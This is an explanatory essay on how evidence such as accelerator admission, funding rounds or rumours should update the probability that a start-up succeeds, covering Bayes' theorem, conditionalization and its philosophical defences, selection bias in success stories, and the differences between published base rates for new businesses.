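# How evidence changes the probability that a venture succeeds

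## The prior, the signal and the posterior

The probability that a new venture will succeed depends on what an observer knows about it. An investor who knows only that a company is a young technology firm might put its chance of great success at 2%, because about 2% of such firms have achieved it. After learning that a selective programme has admitted the company, the investor might raise the estimate to 9%. Bayesian reasoning, named after the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, is the part of probability theory used to update the first estimate to the second using the new evidence.

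An admitted venture can have a 9% chance of success even though only 2% of all such ventures succeed, because the 9% is the share of admitted ventures that succeed. Death rates also differ between a whole population and a group within it. In the United States in 2000, 0.87% of the whole population died, compared with 8.2% of people aged 75 or over, according to the philosopher James Joyce's *Bayes’ Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). For start-ups, Lenny's Newsletter reports that roughly 4.5% of companies from Y Combinator, the best-known programme of this kind, become unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion), compared with 2.5% of other start-ups with venture backing at the seed stage.

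Young companies that aim to grow fast raise money in rounds. Founders begin with savings and with money from friends and family, then turn to angel investors, who are wealthy people investing their own money. The seed round is a start-up's early outside funding. The Series A round usually follows and is the first large round from venture capital funds. *Getting From Seed to Series A Is About a Coin Flip* (Walker, 2024) found that about half of seed-funded start-ups eventually raise one. The names of the rounds are industry convention, and US securities law does not distinguish between them, according to *Early-Stage Investors* (2024), a guide from the SEC, the American securities regulator. An accelerator is a fixed-length programme that admits start-ups in groups and gives them money, advice and contacts, usually in exchange for equity (a share of ownership). *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026)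 describes one accelerator, Y Combinator, which funds around 200 start-ups at a time and has them present to investors at a Demo Day only three months later.

A signal is an observable event that is more or less common among ventures that succeed than among ventures that fail. Admission to an accelerator is a signal, and so is a Series A round.

### Ten thousand ventures

Suppose that in a population of 10,000 ventures, 200 will succeed and 9,800 will fail. Success means an exit (a sale of the company or a listing on a stock exchange) at a value above $500 million. Any other outcome counts as a failure, including a sale for $50 million. The base rate, the share of the population that reaches the stated outcome, is 2%.

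Now a programme selects from the whole population. It admits 10% of the 200 ventures that will succeed, which is 20, and 2% of the 9,800 that will fail, which is 196. Of the 216 ventures admitted, 20 will succeed, or 9.3%.

The 2% is the prior, the probability of success before the observer takes the admission into account. The 9.3% is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The programme turned away or never saw the other 9,784 ventures, which include the remaining 180 successes, a rate of 1.8%. The average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size, is 2%. The observer uses this average until they learn that the venture was admitted, and then uses the rate for admitted ventures.

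### From the ratio to Bayes' theorem

Write S for success, F for failure and A for admission. P(S) is the unconditional probability of success, here 200/10,000. P(S | A), which one reads as "the probability of S given A", is the conditional probability of success, the probability on the supposition that the programme has admitted the venture. The textbook definition is a ratio:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

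In the example P(S and A) is 20/10,000 and P(A) is 216/10,000. The 10,000s cancel and leave 20/216.

Philosophers disagree about whether this ratio defines conditional probability. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that it is not an adequate analysis, because P(A) may be vague, undefined, or zero for something that could happen. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, acknowledges that this objection doesn't apply to head counts in an actual population. He also points out that a frequency is always relative to a reference class, the population in which it is counted, and that conditioning on a further fact just narrows that class. Strictly, then, the "unconditional" 2% is conditional on being one of these 10,000 ventures, and "unconditional" is shorthand for holding that population fixed.

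Bayes' theorem follows from the ratio in two steps. The definition works equally well with S and A exchanged:

P(A | S) = P(S and A) / P(S)

Multiply both sides by P(S), and P(S and A) turns out to equal P(A | S) × P(S). Put that into the first ratio:

P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / P(A)

This is the theorem. With the example's numbers it gives 0.10 × 0.02 / 0.0216, or 9.3%. An observer who does not know the overall admission rate P(A) can build it from its two parts, the successes that the programme admits and the failures that it admits:

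P(A) = P(A | S) × P(S) + P(A | F) × P(F)

That is 0.002 + 0.0196, the 20 and the 196 over again.

Bayes' theorem is mathematically trivial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but it is useful because the probability of the evidence given the outcome is very often easier to find and less subjective than the probability of the outcome given the evidence. For example, a company that applied last month has no outcome yet, but anyone can estimate P(A | S) by taking a list of past exits above $500 million and counting how many of those companies went through the programme.

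### The odds form

There is a version of the theorem that one can do in one's head. It uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To get the odds form, write the theorem once for success and once for failure:

P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / P(A)

P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / P(A)

Then divide the line for success by the line for failure. P(A) appears in both and drops out:

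P(S | A) / P(F | A) = (P(S) / P(F)) × (P(A | S) / P(A | F))

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how often successful ventures show the signal, divided by how often failing ventures show it. In the example it is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. Odds of 1 to 49 therefore become 5 to 49, a probability of 5/54, or 9.3%, as before. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of success and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Even an impressive signal leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally common among successes and failures, because its ratio is then 1.

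Only the ratio enters the formula. The two percentages behind it could both be ten times smaller with no effect on the result. This helps when the percentages are uncertain, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes, one can sometimes put reasonable upper and lower bounds on a likelihood ratio even where its ingredients are vague. Suppose an investor is confident only that a programme's ratio lies somewhere between 3 and 8. With a prior of 2%, the posterior then lies between 5.8% and 14%. That is a wide range, but it excludes both "admission means nothing" and "this one will probably make it". (Measured ratios for real selection decisions are a separate matter; the 5 is invented.)

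### Admission given success, success given admission

In this example, the probability of admission given success, P(A | S), is 10%, and the probability of success given admission, P(S | A), is 9.3%. The similar values make these two different quantities easy to confuse. Both calculations start with the 20 ventures that were admitted and succeeded, but P(A | S) divides them by the 200 successes and P(S | A) divides them by the 216 admissions. The results are close only because the programme happens to admit about as many ventures as will succeed.

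A programme's share of all successes can differ widely from the success rate of the ventures it admits, depending on the programme's size. If it admits 90% of the ventures that will succeed and 18% of those that will fail, it takes in 180 successes and 1,764 failures. The chance that an admitted venture succeeds is 180/1,944, which is still 9.3% because the likelihood ratio is still 5. Its staff can truthfully say that they admitted nine out of ten of the population's successes, but an applicant who takes this to mean that admission brings a 90% chance of success is badly wrong. The success rate can also be the higher of the two figures. A small programme that admits 20 of the successes and only 5 of the failures misses 90% of the successes, yet 80% of the ventures it admits succeed.

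The mortality figures have the same structure. People aged 75 or over accounted for 57% of American deaths in 2000, but 8.2% of people in that age group died that year.

Confusing a conditional probability with its inverse is a well-documented mistake, and the best-known example is medical. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a screening programme in which 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also comes back positive for just under 10% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% probability of having cancer, but in an earlier study cited in the paper, 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%, close to the detection rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's remedy was to present the problem in counts. They imagine a doctor who remembers 1,000 patients. Ten had a certain disease, and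 8 of those showed a symptom, as did 95 of the 990 without the disease. Of the 103 patients with the symptom, 8 were ill, so a new patient with the symptom has about a 7.8% probability of having the disease. The doctor can work this out without a formula or recalling how common the disease is, because the counts already reflect its frequency.

Counts do help, but most answers are still wrong. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of answers were correct when problems used probabilities and about 24% when they used counts. Business people did somewhat better in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015), where 440 management students and executives worked on short problems about suppliers, audits, auctions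 and quality control. They got 19.7% of the answers right with percentages and 38.8% with counts. Among the executives alone, the improvement from 27% to 36% was too small to rule out chance.

Most of the wrong answers in that experiment were too low, whereas the physicians' had been far too high. When the problem used percentages, only about 5% of the answers repeated the detection rate, which is the inversion mistake. About 11% repeated the base rate, ignoring the evidence, and about 14% gave the share of all cases that had both the evidence and the outcome (for the 10,000 ventures, 20/10,000, or 0.2%). When the problem used counts, the inversion mistake was more common, at about 14%. Counts make the arithmetic easy, but one still has to divide by the right total, which for an admitted venture is the number of ventures the programme admitted.

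### When the prior is small

A likelihood ratio of 5 is strong evidence in one sense, but 196 of the 216 ventures admitted to the invented programme still fail. An admitted company is almost ten times as likely to fail as to succeed, because failures outnumbered successes by 49 to 1 before the signal, which reduced those odds only by a factor of 5. To make success more likely than failure from a 2% prior, a signal would need a likelihood ratio above 49. The real Y Combinator fits the general picture. *Founder Backgrounds and Startup Funding* (2025) starts from the fact that for each famous graduate such as Airbnb, many more cannot raise substantial funding or grow.

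Joyce's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes incremental evidence from total evidence. Its example is a man chosen at random from a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a drug test that identifies 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. The probability that he is a user rises from 3% to 22.7%, so he still probably isn't one. The result is strong incremental evidence because it raises the probability more than sevenfold. The total evidence that he is a user, which includes everything relevant, such as the rarity of heroin use, remains weak. The base rate fallacy is mistaking incremental evidence for total evidence. An investor commits it by reasoning that a company will probably succeed because a demanding programme chose it and demanding programmes choose well.

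How far a signal moves the probability also depends on where the probability started. Here is the same likelihood ratio of 5 applied to three priors:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% | 4.98 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 5 to 49 | 9.3% | 4.63 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 55.6% | 2.78 |

The odds grow fivefold in every row, but the probability grows by less. When the outcome is rare, odds and probability are nearly equal, so "five times as likely" is a fair approximation. The approximation fails at a prior of 20%, where multiplying by five would give certainty but the correct posterior is about 56%.

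The table also shows that two investors can agree on how well the programme chooses, both accepting the ratio of 5, and still give the same admitted venture different probabilities of success, such as 9.3% and 55.6%. Their whole disagreement is then about the prior. They have different populations in mind or mean different things by success, so further argument about the quality of the programme will not bring their estimates closer.

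## When a conditional probability should become the new probability

Bayes' theorem relates probabilities held at the same time. Suppose that on Monday an investor gives a venture a 2% chance of success, meaning an exit above $500 million, and a 9.3% chance if a certain programme admits it. On Tuesday she learns that the programme has admitted it, and she raises her probability of success to 30%. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms of probability do not determine what someone in her position should believe on Tuesday. Her Monday probabilities were consistent with one another, and so are her Tuesday ones, provided that she now gives failure 70%. The theorem connects the 2% with the 9.3%, both held on Monday, but does not constrain how her probabilities change from Monday to Tuesday.

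Conditionalization is the rule that does. Her new probability should equal her old conditional probability:

P_new(S) = P_old(S | E)

Here E is everything she has learned in between, and she must be certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the rule into two steps: setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. In the population of 10,000 ventures, the probabilities on Monday were 0.20% for admission and success, 1.96% for admission and failure, 1.80% for success without admission, and 96.04% for failure without admission. Tuesday's news excludes the two possibilities without admission. Multiplying the other two probabilities by about 46 gives 9.3% for success and 90.7% for failure.

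The rule's substantive requirement is the common factor. All 20 successes and all 196 failures were admitted, so learning of the admission gives no reason to change the ratio between them. An investor who raises the probability of success to 30% changes that ratio without a reason. This is a decent intuitive case for the rule, but philosophers have wanted a firmer one, and they have two main arguments.

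### A bet that loses either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which a person considers fair, that together lose her money whatever happens. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller reported in print in 1973. The example here has the same three-bet structure as the one in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008), but the evidence is a funding round and the sums are different.

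A start-up is trying to raise its Series A. An investor thinks it has a 50% chance of closing the round and, if it does, a 20% chance of eventual success. (The figures are generous, to keep the arithmetic easy.) But she also plans to put success at 30% if the round closes. A bookmaker who knows her plan proposes three trades:

1. Today she sells him, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if the venture succeeds. If the round does not close, she returns the $20 and the ticket is void.
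2. Today she buys, for $5, a ticket that pays $10 if the round closes.
3. If the round closes, she buys, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the venture succeeds.

Each price is fair by the probability she holds when she trades.

| What happens | Ticket sold for $20 | Ticket bought for $5 | Ticket bought for $30 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No round | $0 | −$5 | no trade | −$5 |
| Round, then success | −$80 | +$5 | +$70 | −$5 |
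| Round, then failure | +$20 | +$5 | −$30 | −$5 |

She has sold a ticket at 20 that she plans to buy back at 30, and the small bet on the round spreads that loss so that she also loses money if no round closes. If she planned to move to 10% instead, the bookmaker would reverse the two trades on success and leave the bet on the round unchanged. He can guarantee himself a profit unless she plans to move to exactly 20%.

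The argument depends on three premises. First, a person's probability for an event determines the price at which she should consider a bet on it fair. Second, anyone who trades at those prices and plans to update other than by conditionalization will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money overall. This premise is mathematical, and the table gives an example. Third, a rational person's own opinions and plans should not expose her to a sure loss. A rational person should therefore plan to conditionalize.

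The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people hate betting and would refuse a ticket at any price. This is a bigger problem for a premise about what people will do than for one about which prices they regard as fair. A more serious objection is that two business partners who put success at 20% and 30% can be exploited in the same way as a pair, yet nobody concludes that either partner is irrational. It is therefore unclear why an investor must agree with the person she was on Monday.

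Defenders answer that the argument is about her plan. On Monday she holds the conditional probability of 20% and already intends to move to 30%, so she is pricing one bet in two ways at the same time, which the partners are not. This is a good answer, but it narrows the conclusion. If an investor has no plan and simply finds herself at 30% on Tuesday, the bookmaker had no way on Monday to choose bets that would guarantee her a loss. The argument therefore supports planning to conditionalize, but showing that she should carry out the plan requires a further premise.

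There is also the complaint that losing money is a practical misfortune, whereas the question was what to believe.

### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defended conditionalization without appealing to money. They proved that, under certain conditions, it is the only updating rule that a person should expect to leave her with the most accurate probabilities.

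Squared error is one common measure of inaccuracy. If a venture succeeds, an estimate of x earns a penalty of (1 − x)², and if it fails, a penalty of x². On Monday the investor chooses the estimate x that she will give to any venture the programme admits. Over the 216 admitted ventures, the penalties add up to

20(1 − x)² + 196x²

The total is smallest when 20(1 − x) = 196x, which gives x = 20/216, the same 9.3% as before. The total is then 18.1. It is 19.3 if she ignores the admission and stays at 2%, and 27.4 if she jumps to 30%, so by this measure overreacting to the admission is much worse than ignoring it.

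The proof assumes that accuracy is what makes probabilities good, and that one should choose the rule with the highest expected accuracy, judged by one's current probabilities. It also assumes that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with consistent probabilities expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. Squared error has this property, but plain distance from the truth does not. With plain distance, the total would be 20(1 − x) + 196x, which is smallest at x = 0, so the investor would do best to give every admitted venture no chance of success. A critic can fairly say that the proof depends much on strict propriety. The usual reply is that a measure without it would lead someone with a reasonable probability of 9.3% to change it to zero without new evidence, and that a measure with this effect is a poor guide to what to believe.

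The difficulty about time also arises here, because the investor's expectation dates from Monday. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends a version of the argument that addresses this difficulty. Its author had proposed the argument with Hannes Leitgeb and later abandoned it, before returning to it in this paper. In this version, the person does the sum just after receiving the evidence, using her old probabilities as weights but including only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. For the investor, those are the 20 and the 196, so she does the same sum as above, but on Tuesday. Anyone who doubts that she should still use the old weights on Tuesday will also doubt this premise. However, she needs some starting weights, and nothing she has learned distinguishes one admitted venture from another.

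### All of the evidence

The E in the rule has to include everything the person has learned. Suppose a founder hears in the same week that the programme has admitted her venture and that the venture has lost its main customer. Of the 216 admitted ventures, say 60 lose their main customer at this stage: 2 of the 20 successes and 58 of the 196 failures. Her probability of success is then 2/60, or 3.3%.

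The 9.3% is still correct for an outsider who has heard only about the admission. It is also still a true statistic about admitted ventures, but it is no longer the founder's probability. The order in which she gets the two pieces of news makes no difference, because either way she ends up with the same 60 ventures. It matters that the 2 and the 58 are counts of admitted ventures, because a figure for how often ventures in general lose a customer might not apply to admitted ones, and overlapping signals are easy to count twice.

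Nobody can list everything they know, so in practice the requirement to use all of it matters for the facts that would change the estimate. A founder usually knows more of these facts than anyone outside the company, so her estimate can differ from an investor's even if both have reasoned well.

Taken strictly, the rule also allows no change of mind without new evidence, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who in 1915 worked out that general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He made no new observation, yet he rightly became more confident in the theory. Founders are in the same position when they work out, from accounts they have had for months, that their money will run out in March. Conditionalization cannot account for this because it assumes that a person has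 already drawn every logical consequence of what she knows. An obvious repair is to count the discovery of a consequence as evidence, although this means giving up that assumption.

### How the news arrived

How someone learned a fact is part of their total evidence. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 seed-funded ventures raise a Series A, which is about the share Walker found, and that 25 of those 500 succeed, as do 5 of the other 500. The base rate of success is then 3%, and the rate among ventures that raised the round is 5%.

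An investor who picks a venture at random, looks up its funding history and finds a Series A should move from 3% to 5%. Now suppose instead that she reads about the round in an email from the owner, and that owners send a single line of good news. Those with fast-growing revenue write about revenue. Those with a Series A and nothing better write about the Series A. Among the 500 ventures with a round, 15 of the 25 future successes and 75 of the 475 future failures have revenue to boast of. That leaves 10 successes and 400 failures whose owners write about the round:

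P(success | the owner wrote about the round) = 10/410 = 2.4%

The investor should end up slightly below the 3% she started from, even though the email is true and a Series A is a good sign. If instead the owners of strong ventures announced their rounds and the owners of weak ones raised money quietly, an announcement should raise her probability above 5%.

A third way to hear about a round is from a magazine that profiles only ventures that have already succeeded. The reader can be certain of the venture's success before she reads about its Series A, so learning about the round doesn't change the probability.

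Hutchison (1999) argued that the standard rule goes wrong when it leaves out the procedure that delivered the information. One of his examples was the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is and always opens another door without it, opens door 3. Conditionalizing on "the car is not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, but conditionalizing on "the host opened door 3" gives door 2 a probability of two thirds. The host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but he could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. In the usual version, he chooses between them at random.

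Schoenfield (2017) proved this point formally in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*. In general, the policy with the highest expected accuracy on learning P is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned P. Under the assumptions Greaves and Wallace made, this is the same as conditionalizing on P. They assumed that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and, implicitly, that a person is certain that whatever she learns will be true. Together, these assumptions mean that she will learn each possible piece of evidence exactly when it is true. The investor with the emails does not meet this condition, because 500 ventures raise a Series A but she hears of it from only 410.

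A defender of the ordinary rule might answer that the investor's evidence was that an email arrived about a Series A, not that the company raised one, and that the rule works when the evidence is stated properly. Schoenfield considers this reply using a radio report of rain in Singapore. The defender can say that the listener's evidence is the report rather than the rain, but the radio might produce only static while the report goes out. The defender can then say that the evidence is the experience of hearing the report, but a listener can fail to notice the newsreader's accent. The reply succeeds only if people learn every learnable fact about their experience, and learn nothing else directly. The philosophical disagreement is real, but both sides would tell the investor to condition on the email.

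The theorems behind the Dutch book argument also assume that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive. Gallow concludes from cases where they are not that the argument is invalid. Schoenfield's conclusion about accuracy is less severe, because changing what one conditions on restores the result.

### Success stories

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that books and articles about successful companies select their evidence twice. They leave out the failures, and from the successes they pick those that share some feature. In the paper's example, 4 of the 5 showcased successes have a feature, but only 6 of all 17 successes have it, and it is more common among failures.

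Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people discount for a biased selection of examples. They used five start-ups worth over $1 billion, each with one founder who had finished college and another who had dropped out. One group saw the names of the graduates, another saw the dropouts, and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, drawn from a representative database, was more likely to have founded such a company, with a $1 bonus if their pick had done so. Among the 1,317 people in the analysis, 87% of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts. Both groups that saw examples had confirmed before betting that the selection was biased, and most people in all three groups said they were at least fairly confident.

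As the paper notes, the forced choice between two options probably makes the shift look larger than it was, since even a slight change of opinion can flip a bet. But the right shift was close to zero. Anyone who looks for five successful graduates will find them whether or not graduates do better, so the examples have a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that question. The participants knew the examples had been selected but still treated them roughly like a fair sample.

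A collection of successes can support an inference about a feature if it is representative of successes and the reader knows how common the feature is in the whole population. In the population of 1,000 ventures, 25 of the 30 successes (83%) raised a Series A, compared with 50% of all ventures. Knowing that a venture raised a Series A therefore multiplies its probability of success by 83/50, or 1.67, which raises the 3% base rate to the 5% success rate among ventures with a Series A. Lifchits and colleagues doubt that popular success stories meet either condition. For rare outcomes, they mention a sounder design that collects many successes, adds a random sample of failures and corrects for the different sampling rates.

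### Rumours and other uncertain evidence

Conditionalization requires certainty about the evidence, and much of what investors hear is gossip. Suppose that word goes round that a start-up has a term sheet, the document in which an investor sets out the terms on which it proposes to invest. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. With T for "the venture has a term sheet":

P_new(S) = P_old(S | T) × P_new(T) + P_old(S | not T) × P_new(not T)

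The new probability is an average of the two conditional probabilities, and the weights are how far the person now believes T and its negation. To keep to the same 1,000 ventures, suppose that the ventures with term sheets are exactly those that will raise a Series A. The chance of success is then 5% with a term sheet and 1% without. Before the rumour the investor gave the term sheet 50%, which makes success 3%. If she now believes the rumour at 70%, she gets

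0.05 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 3.8%

If she later sees the signed document, the 70% becomes 100%, the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization, and her probability of success becomes 5%. A firm denial from a source she trusts completely would lower it to 1%.

The 70% in the formula is easy to get wrong. It is her probability of a term sheet after hearing the rumour, which need not equal the reliability of her source. A source might report a term sheet for 70% of the ventures that have one and for 30% of those that don't. His report would raise her probability of a term sheet to 70% only because she started at 50%. If she had started at 10%, the same report would raise it to 21%, and her probability of success would be 1.8%.

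When she has figures like these for her source, she can skip Jeffrey's rule and conditionalize on having heard the report. The rule is most useful when she has no such figures. For instance, a founder's tone of voice on the telephone might leave her thinking that a deal is near, even though she could not say exactly what she heard.

Jeffrey's rule holds the conditional probabilities of 5% and 1% fixed while the weights change, a property philosophers call rigidity. Rigidity causes a problem when the source later turns out to be bad. Before the rumour, the investor's opinion of the gossip's honesty was independent of her opinion about the term sheet. If she raises T to 70% and leaves everything conditional on T unchanged, the two remain independent. Her 70% therefore doesn't change when she discovers that he invented the story, which is absurd. Jonathan Weisberg raised this objection in 2009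 against both ordinary conditionalization and Jeffrey's version. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, responds with a new rule for evidence whose force depends on background beliefs. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* defends Jeffrey, arguing that the new rule is only a special case of Jeffrey's and just as rigid.

For practical purposes the investor can avoid the trap by including the source's honesty among the things she reassesses. After the rumour she might divide her belief as follows:

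| | Term sheet | No term sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source | 60% | 20% |
| Invented story | 10% | 10% |

The total probability of the term sheet is still 70%. But if she learns that he made the story up, only the bottom row remains, the probability of the term sheet drops back to 50%, and the chance of success returns to 3%.

Rigidity can also fail when the fact itself is certain. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, considers cases where someone learns that something is true and at the same time changes her view of what made it true. For example, a new fund with a strong record may have led a Series A, or the existing shareholders may have put in more money to keep the company going. Suppose the probability of success is 8% after the first kind of round and 2% after the second, and the investor had thought the two equally likely, which gives the earlier 5%. If she learns of the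 round in a way that leaves her 90% confident that a new fund led it, her probability of success should be 7.4%. Under Yablo's proposed rule, "active conditioning", learning can change both her confidence that there was a round and her view of which kind it was.

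## What the base rate measures

The prior for a start-up normally comes from a base rate, but there is no single success rate for start-ups. Published figures differ in population, outcome and time span, and a percentage means little unless all three are specified.

*The payoff and probability of obtaining venture capital* (Carey, 2014), written for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 1% of new companies that want venture capital ever obtain it. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) found that about 30% of the start-ups one investor considered raised at least $1 million. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models predict founders' success, put the rate of very large outcomes at 1.9%. Official survival rates are higher. *Business demography, UK: 2024* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) gives a five-year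 survival rate of 38.4% for British businesses. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports 51.6% for American ones, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 34.7% over ten years.

| Population | Outcome | Time span | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US companies that want venture capital | Obtain any | No limit | About 1% | 80,000 Hours |
| Start-ups that a Chicago fund considered in 2015–2021 but did not analyse closely | Raise at least $1 million of venture capital | To March 2024 | 30% | Jang and Kaplan |
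| The same start-ups | Raise at least $10 million | To March 2024 | 10% | Jang and Kaplan |
| US start-ups, mostly from 2010–2018, with over $100,000 raised | Exit above $500 million, or more than $500 million raised | About eight years | 1.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| UK businesses born in 2019 | Still active | Five years | 38.4% | Office for National Statistics |
| US private-sector businesses born in 2019 | Still operating | Five years | 51.6% | Rim |
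| US private-sector establishments born in 2013 | Still operating | Ten years | 34.7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

### One per cent and thirty per cent

Carey reached his 1% in two ways. The first is to divide the number of companies that get a first venture capital deal each year by the number that want one. Americans start between 2 and 10 million companies a year, mostly corner shops, restaurants and similar businesses. Perhaps 2% to 6% of all these companies, or 40,000 to 600,000, want venture capital. About 1,350 companies a year receive a first deal, which is roughly 0.2% to 3.4% of those that want one. The second way is to ask investors what share of applicants they fund. Their answers range from about 0.1% to 1% per investor, and a company can apply to many investors.

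The 2% to 6% is the weakest number here. The lower part of that range comes from research on small firms that already had employees, but the largest of Carey's estimates of new companies consists of businesses with none. Multiplying 2% to 4% by only the 800,000 or so new employers each year gives 16,000 to 32,000 companies seeking a deal, of which 4% to 8% would get one. Those success rates are probably too high, since some founders seek money before they hire anyone. Still, this one defensible change to the denominator changes the answer by a factor of four or more.

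Jang and Kaplan used a fund's list of the companies it had considered. The fund backs very young companies in the American Midwest and tries to see every start-up there that wants seed money. Of the 8,815 deals on the list, they excluded 525 that were too far along and 361 that the fund had analysed closely. They looked up the remaining 7,929 companies in PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, and assumed that any company they could not find had raised nothing. By March 2024, 47% had raised some venture capital, 30% at least $1 million and 2% at least $50 million.

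The two estimates differ mainly because the companies on the fund's list had already come to an investor's attention. Carey's hopefuls include people who would like venture capital but never get a meeting. The fund had found more than half of its companies itself, through accelerators and conferences, for example, so some had already been through one round of selection. Success rates of 1% for all hopefuls and 30% for those on lists like this one are consistent if such lists cover no more than about one hopeful in thirty.

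Carey's second method also measures something different, namely one investor's acceptance rate, which is a poor guide to a company's chance of finding an investor. The Chicago fund invested in 114 of its 8,815 deals, or 1.3%, and would have given Carey that figure had he asked. But 30% of the companies it passed over without close analysis raised at least $1 million from someone else.

The outcomes don't match either. Jang and Kaplan prefer the 30% that passed the $1 million threshold to the 47% because they suspect that PitchBook defines venture capital liberally. They describe the money as raised after the fund saw the company, but their totals include earlier rounds. Companies raised an average of $5.1 million, including $1.3 million before the fund saw them. Some of the 30% may therefore have already passed the threshold by then.

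Interviewed in Chicago Booth's *For Startups, the First $1 Million Is the Easy Part*, Kaplan said the figure may be high because investors are not very discerning, the period was unusually favorable, or this fund saw better companies than average. He guessed that it was a bit of each. In the paper, he and Jang say they cannot tell whether 30% is the general rate or a result of good deal flow. The estimate falls to 24% without the 2,891 companies that the fund turned down for being outside its region. For a founder who has only an idea, something near Carey's range is a better starting point than either 30% or 24%.

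### Very large outcomes and survival

VCBench uses a much stricter definition of success. Its successful founders are those whose latest company sold for, listed at or raised more than $500 million. Its failures are companies that initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million but had no exit and no substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $200 million in its seventh year fits neither definition.

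Chen and colleagues do not show how they calculated the 1.9%, but their other numbers allow a rough check. They estimate that about 5,000 American start-ups a year raised more than $100,000 between 2010 and 2018, or 45,000 in total, and their dataset contains 810 successful founders. Dividing 810 by 45,000 gives 1.8%. The success rate within the dataset is 9%, because it has only 9,000 founders and the compilers included far more successes than a random sample would contain. An investor who used 9% as a prior would overestimate the probability of success by a factor of almost five.

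Survival statistics cover every kind of business, and their definition of success is lenient. The Office for National Statistics' *Five-year business survival rate* explains that a British business has survived five years if it had any turnover or employment in the fifth calendar year after its birth. A business that registered in December 2019 and made its last sale in January 2024 counts as a survivor.

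The British and American rates differ partly because they cover different kinds of businesses. The American figure covers only businesses with employees, whereas most new British businesses are sole proprietors or have a single employee. Large numbers of companies registered at one address also distort the British figures, and helped to lower the West Midlands' rate to 30.6%, compared with 43.5% in the South West. Even counts of existing businesses vary between agencies. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026) found that two American agencies' totals for private employers' establishments differed by roughly 1.6 million in 2023.

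Annual death rates are a poor substitute for survival rates. *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 9.4% of active British businesses died in 2025. At that rate, 61% would survive five years, and at the higher death rates of 2020 to 2024, 56% would. The actual five-year survival rate for businesses born in 2019 was 38.4%. The death rate covers businesses of every age, and young ones die faster. A fifth of American establishments born in 2013 closed in their first year.

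A survival rate can also exclude the best outcomes. In Jang and Kaplan's data, an acquired company counts as not surviving, so they report acquisitions separately. By their measures, 42% of the 7,929 companies had survived and 7% had been acquired.

### One venture in several classes

If another investor refers an Indiana company that makes software for clinics to the Chicago fund, and the fund passes it over without close analysis but not because of its location, the company belongs to three groups with different rates of raising $1 million. The rate is 30% among all the companies that the fund passed over without close analysis, 24% among those that it did not reject for their location, and about 47% among those that another investor had referred.

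This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule eliminates the 30%, because the other two classes are narrower. It does not settle whether to use 24% or 47%, because neither class contains the other. The right class would be companies both in the region and referred by an investor, but Jang and Kaplan give no figure for it, and the other two figures do not determine it. Reichenbach recognised this difficulty and proposed collecting more data.

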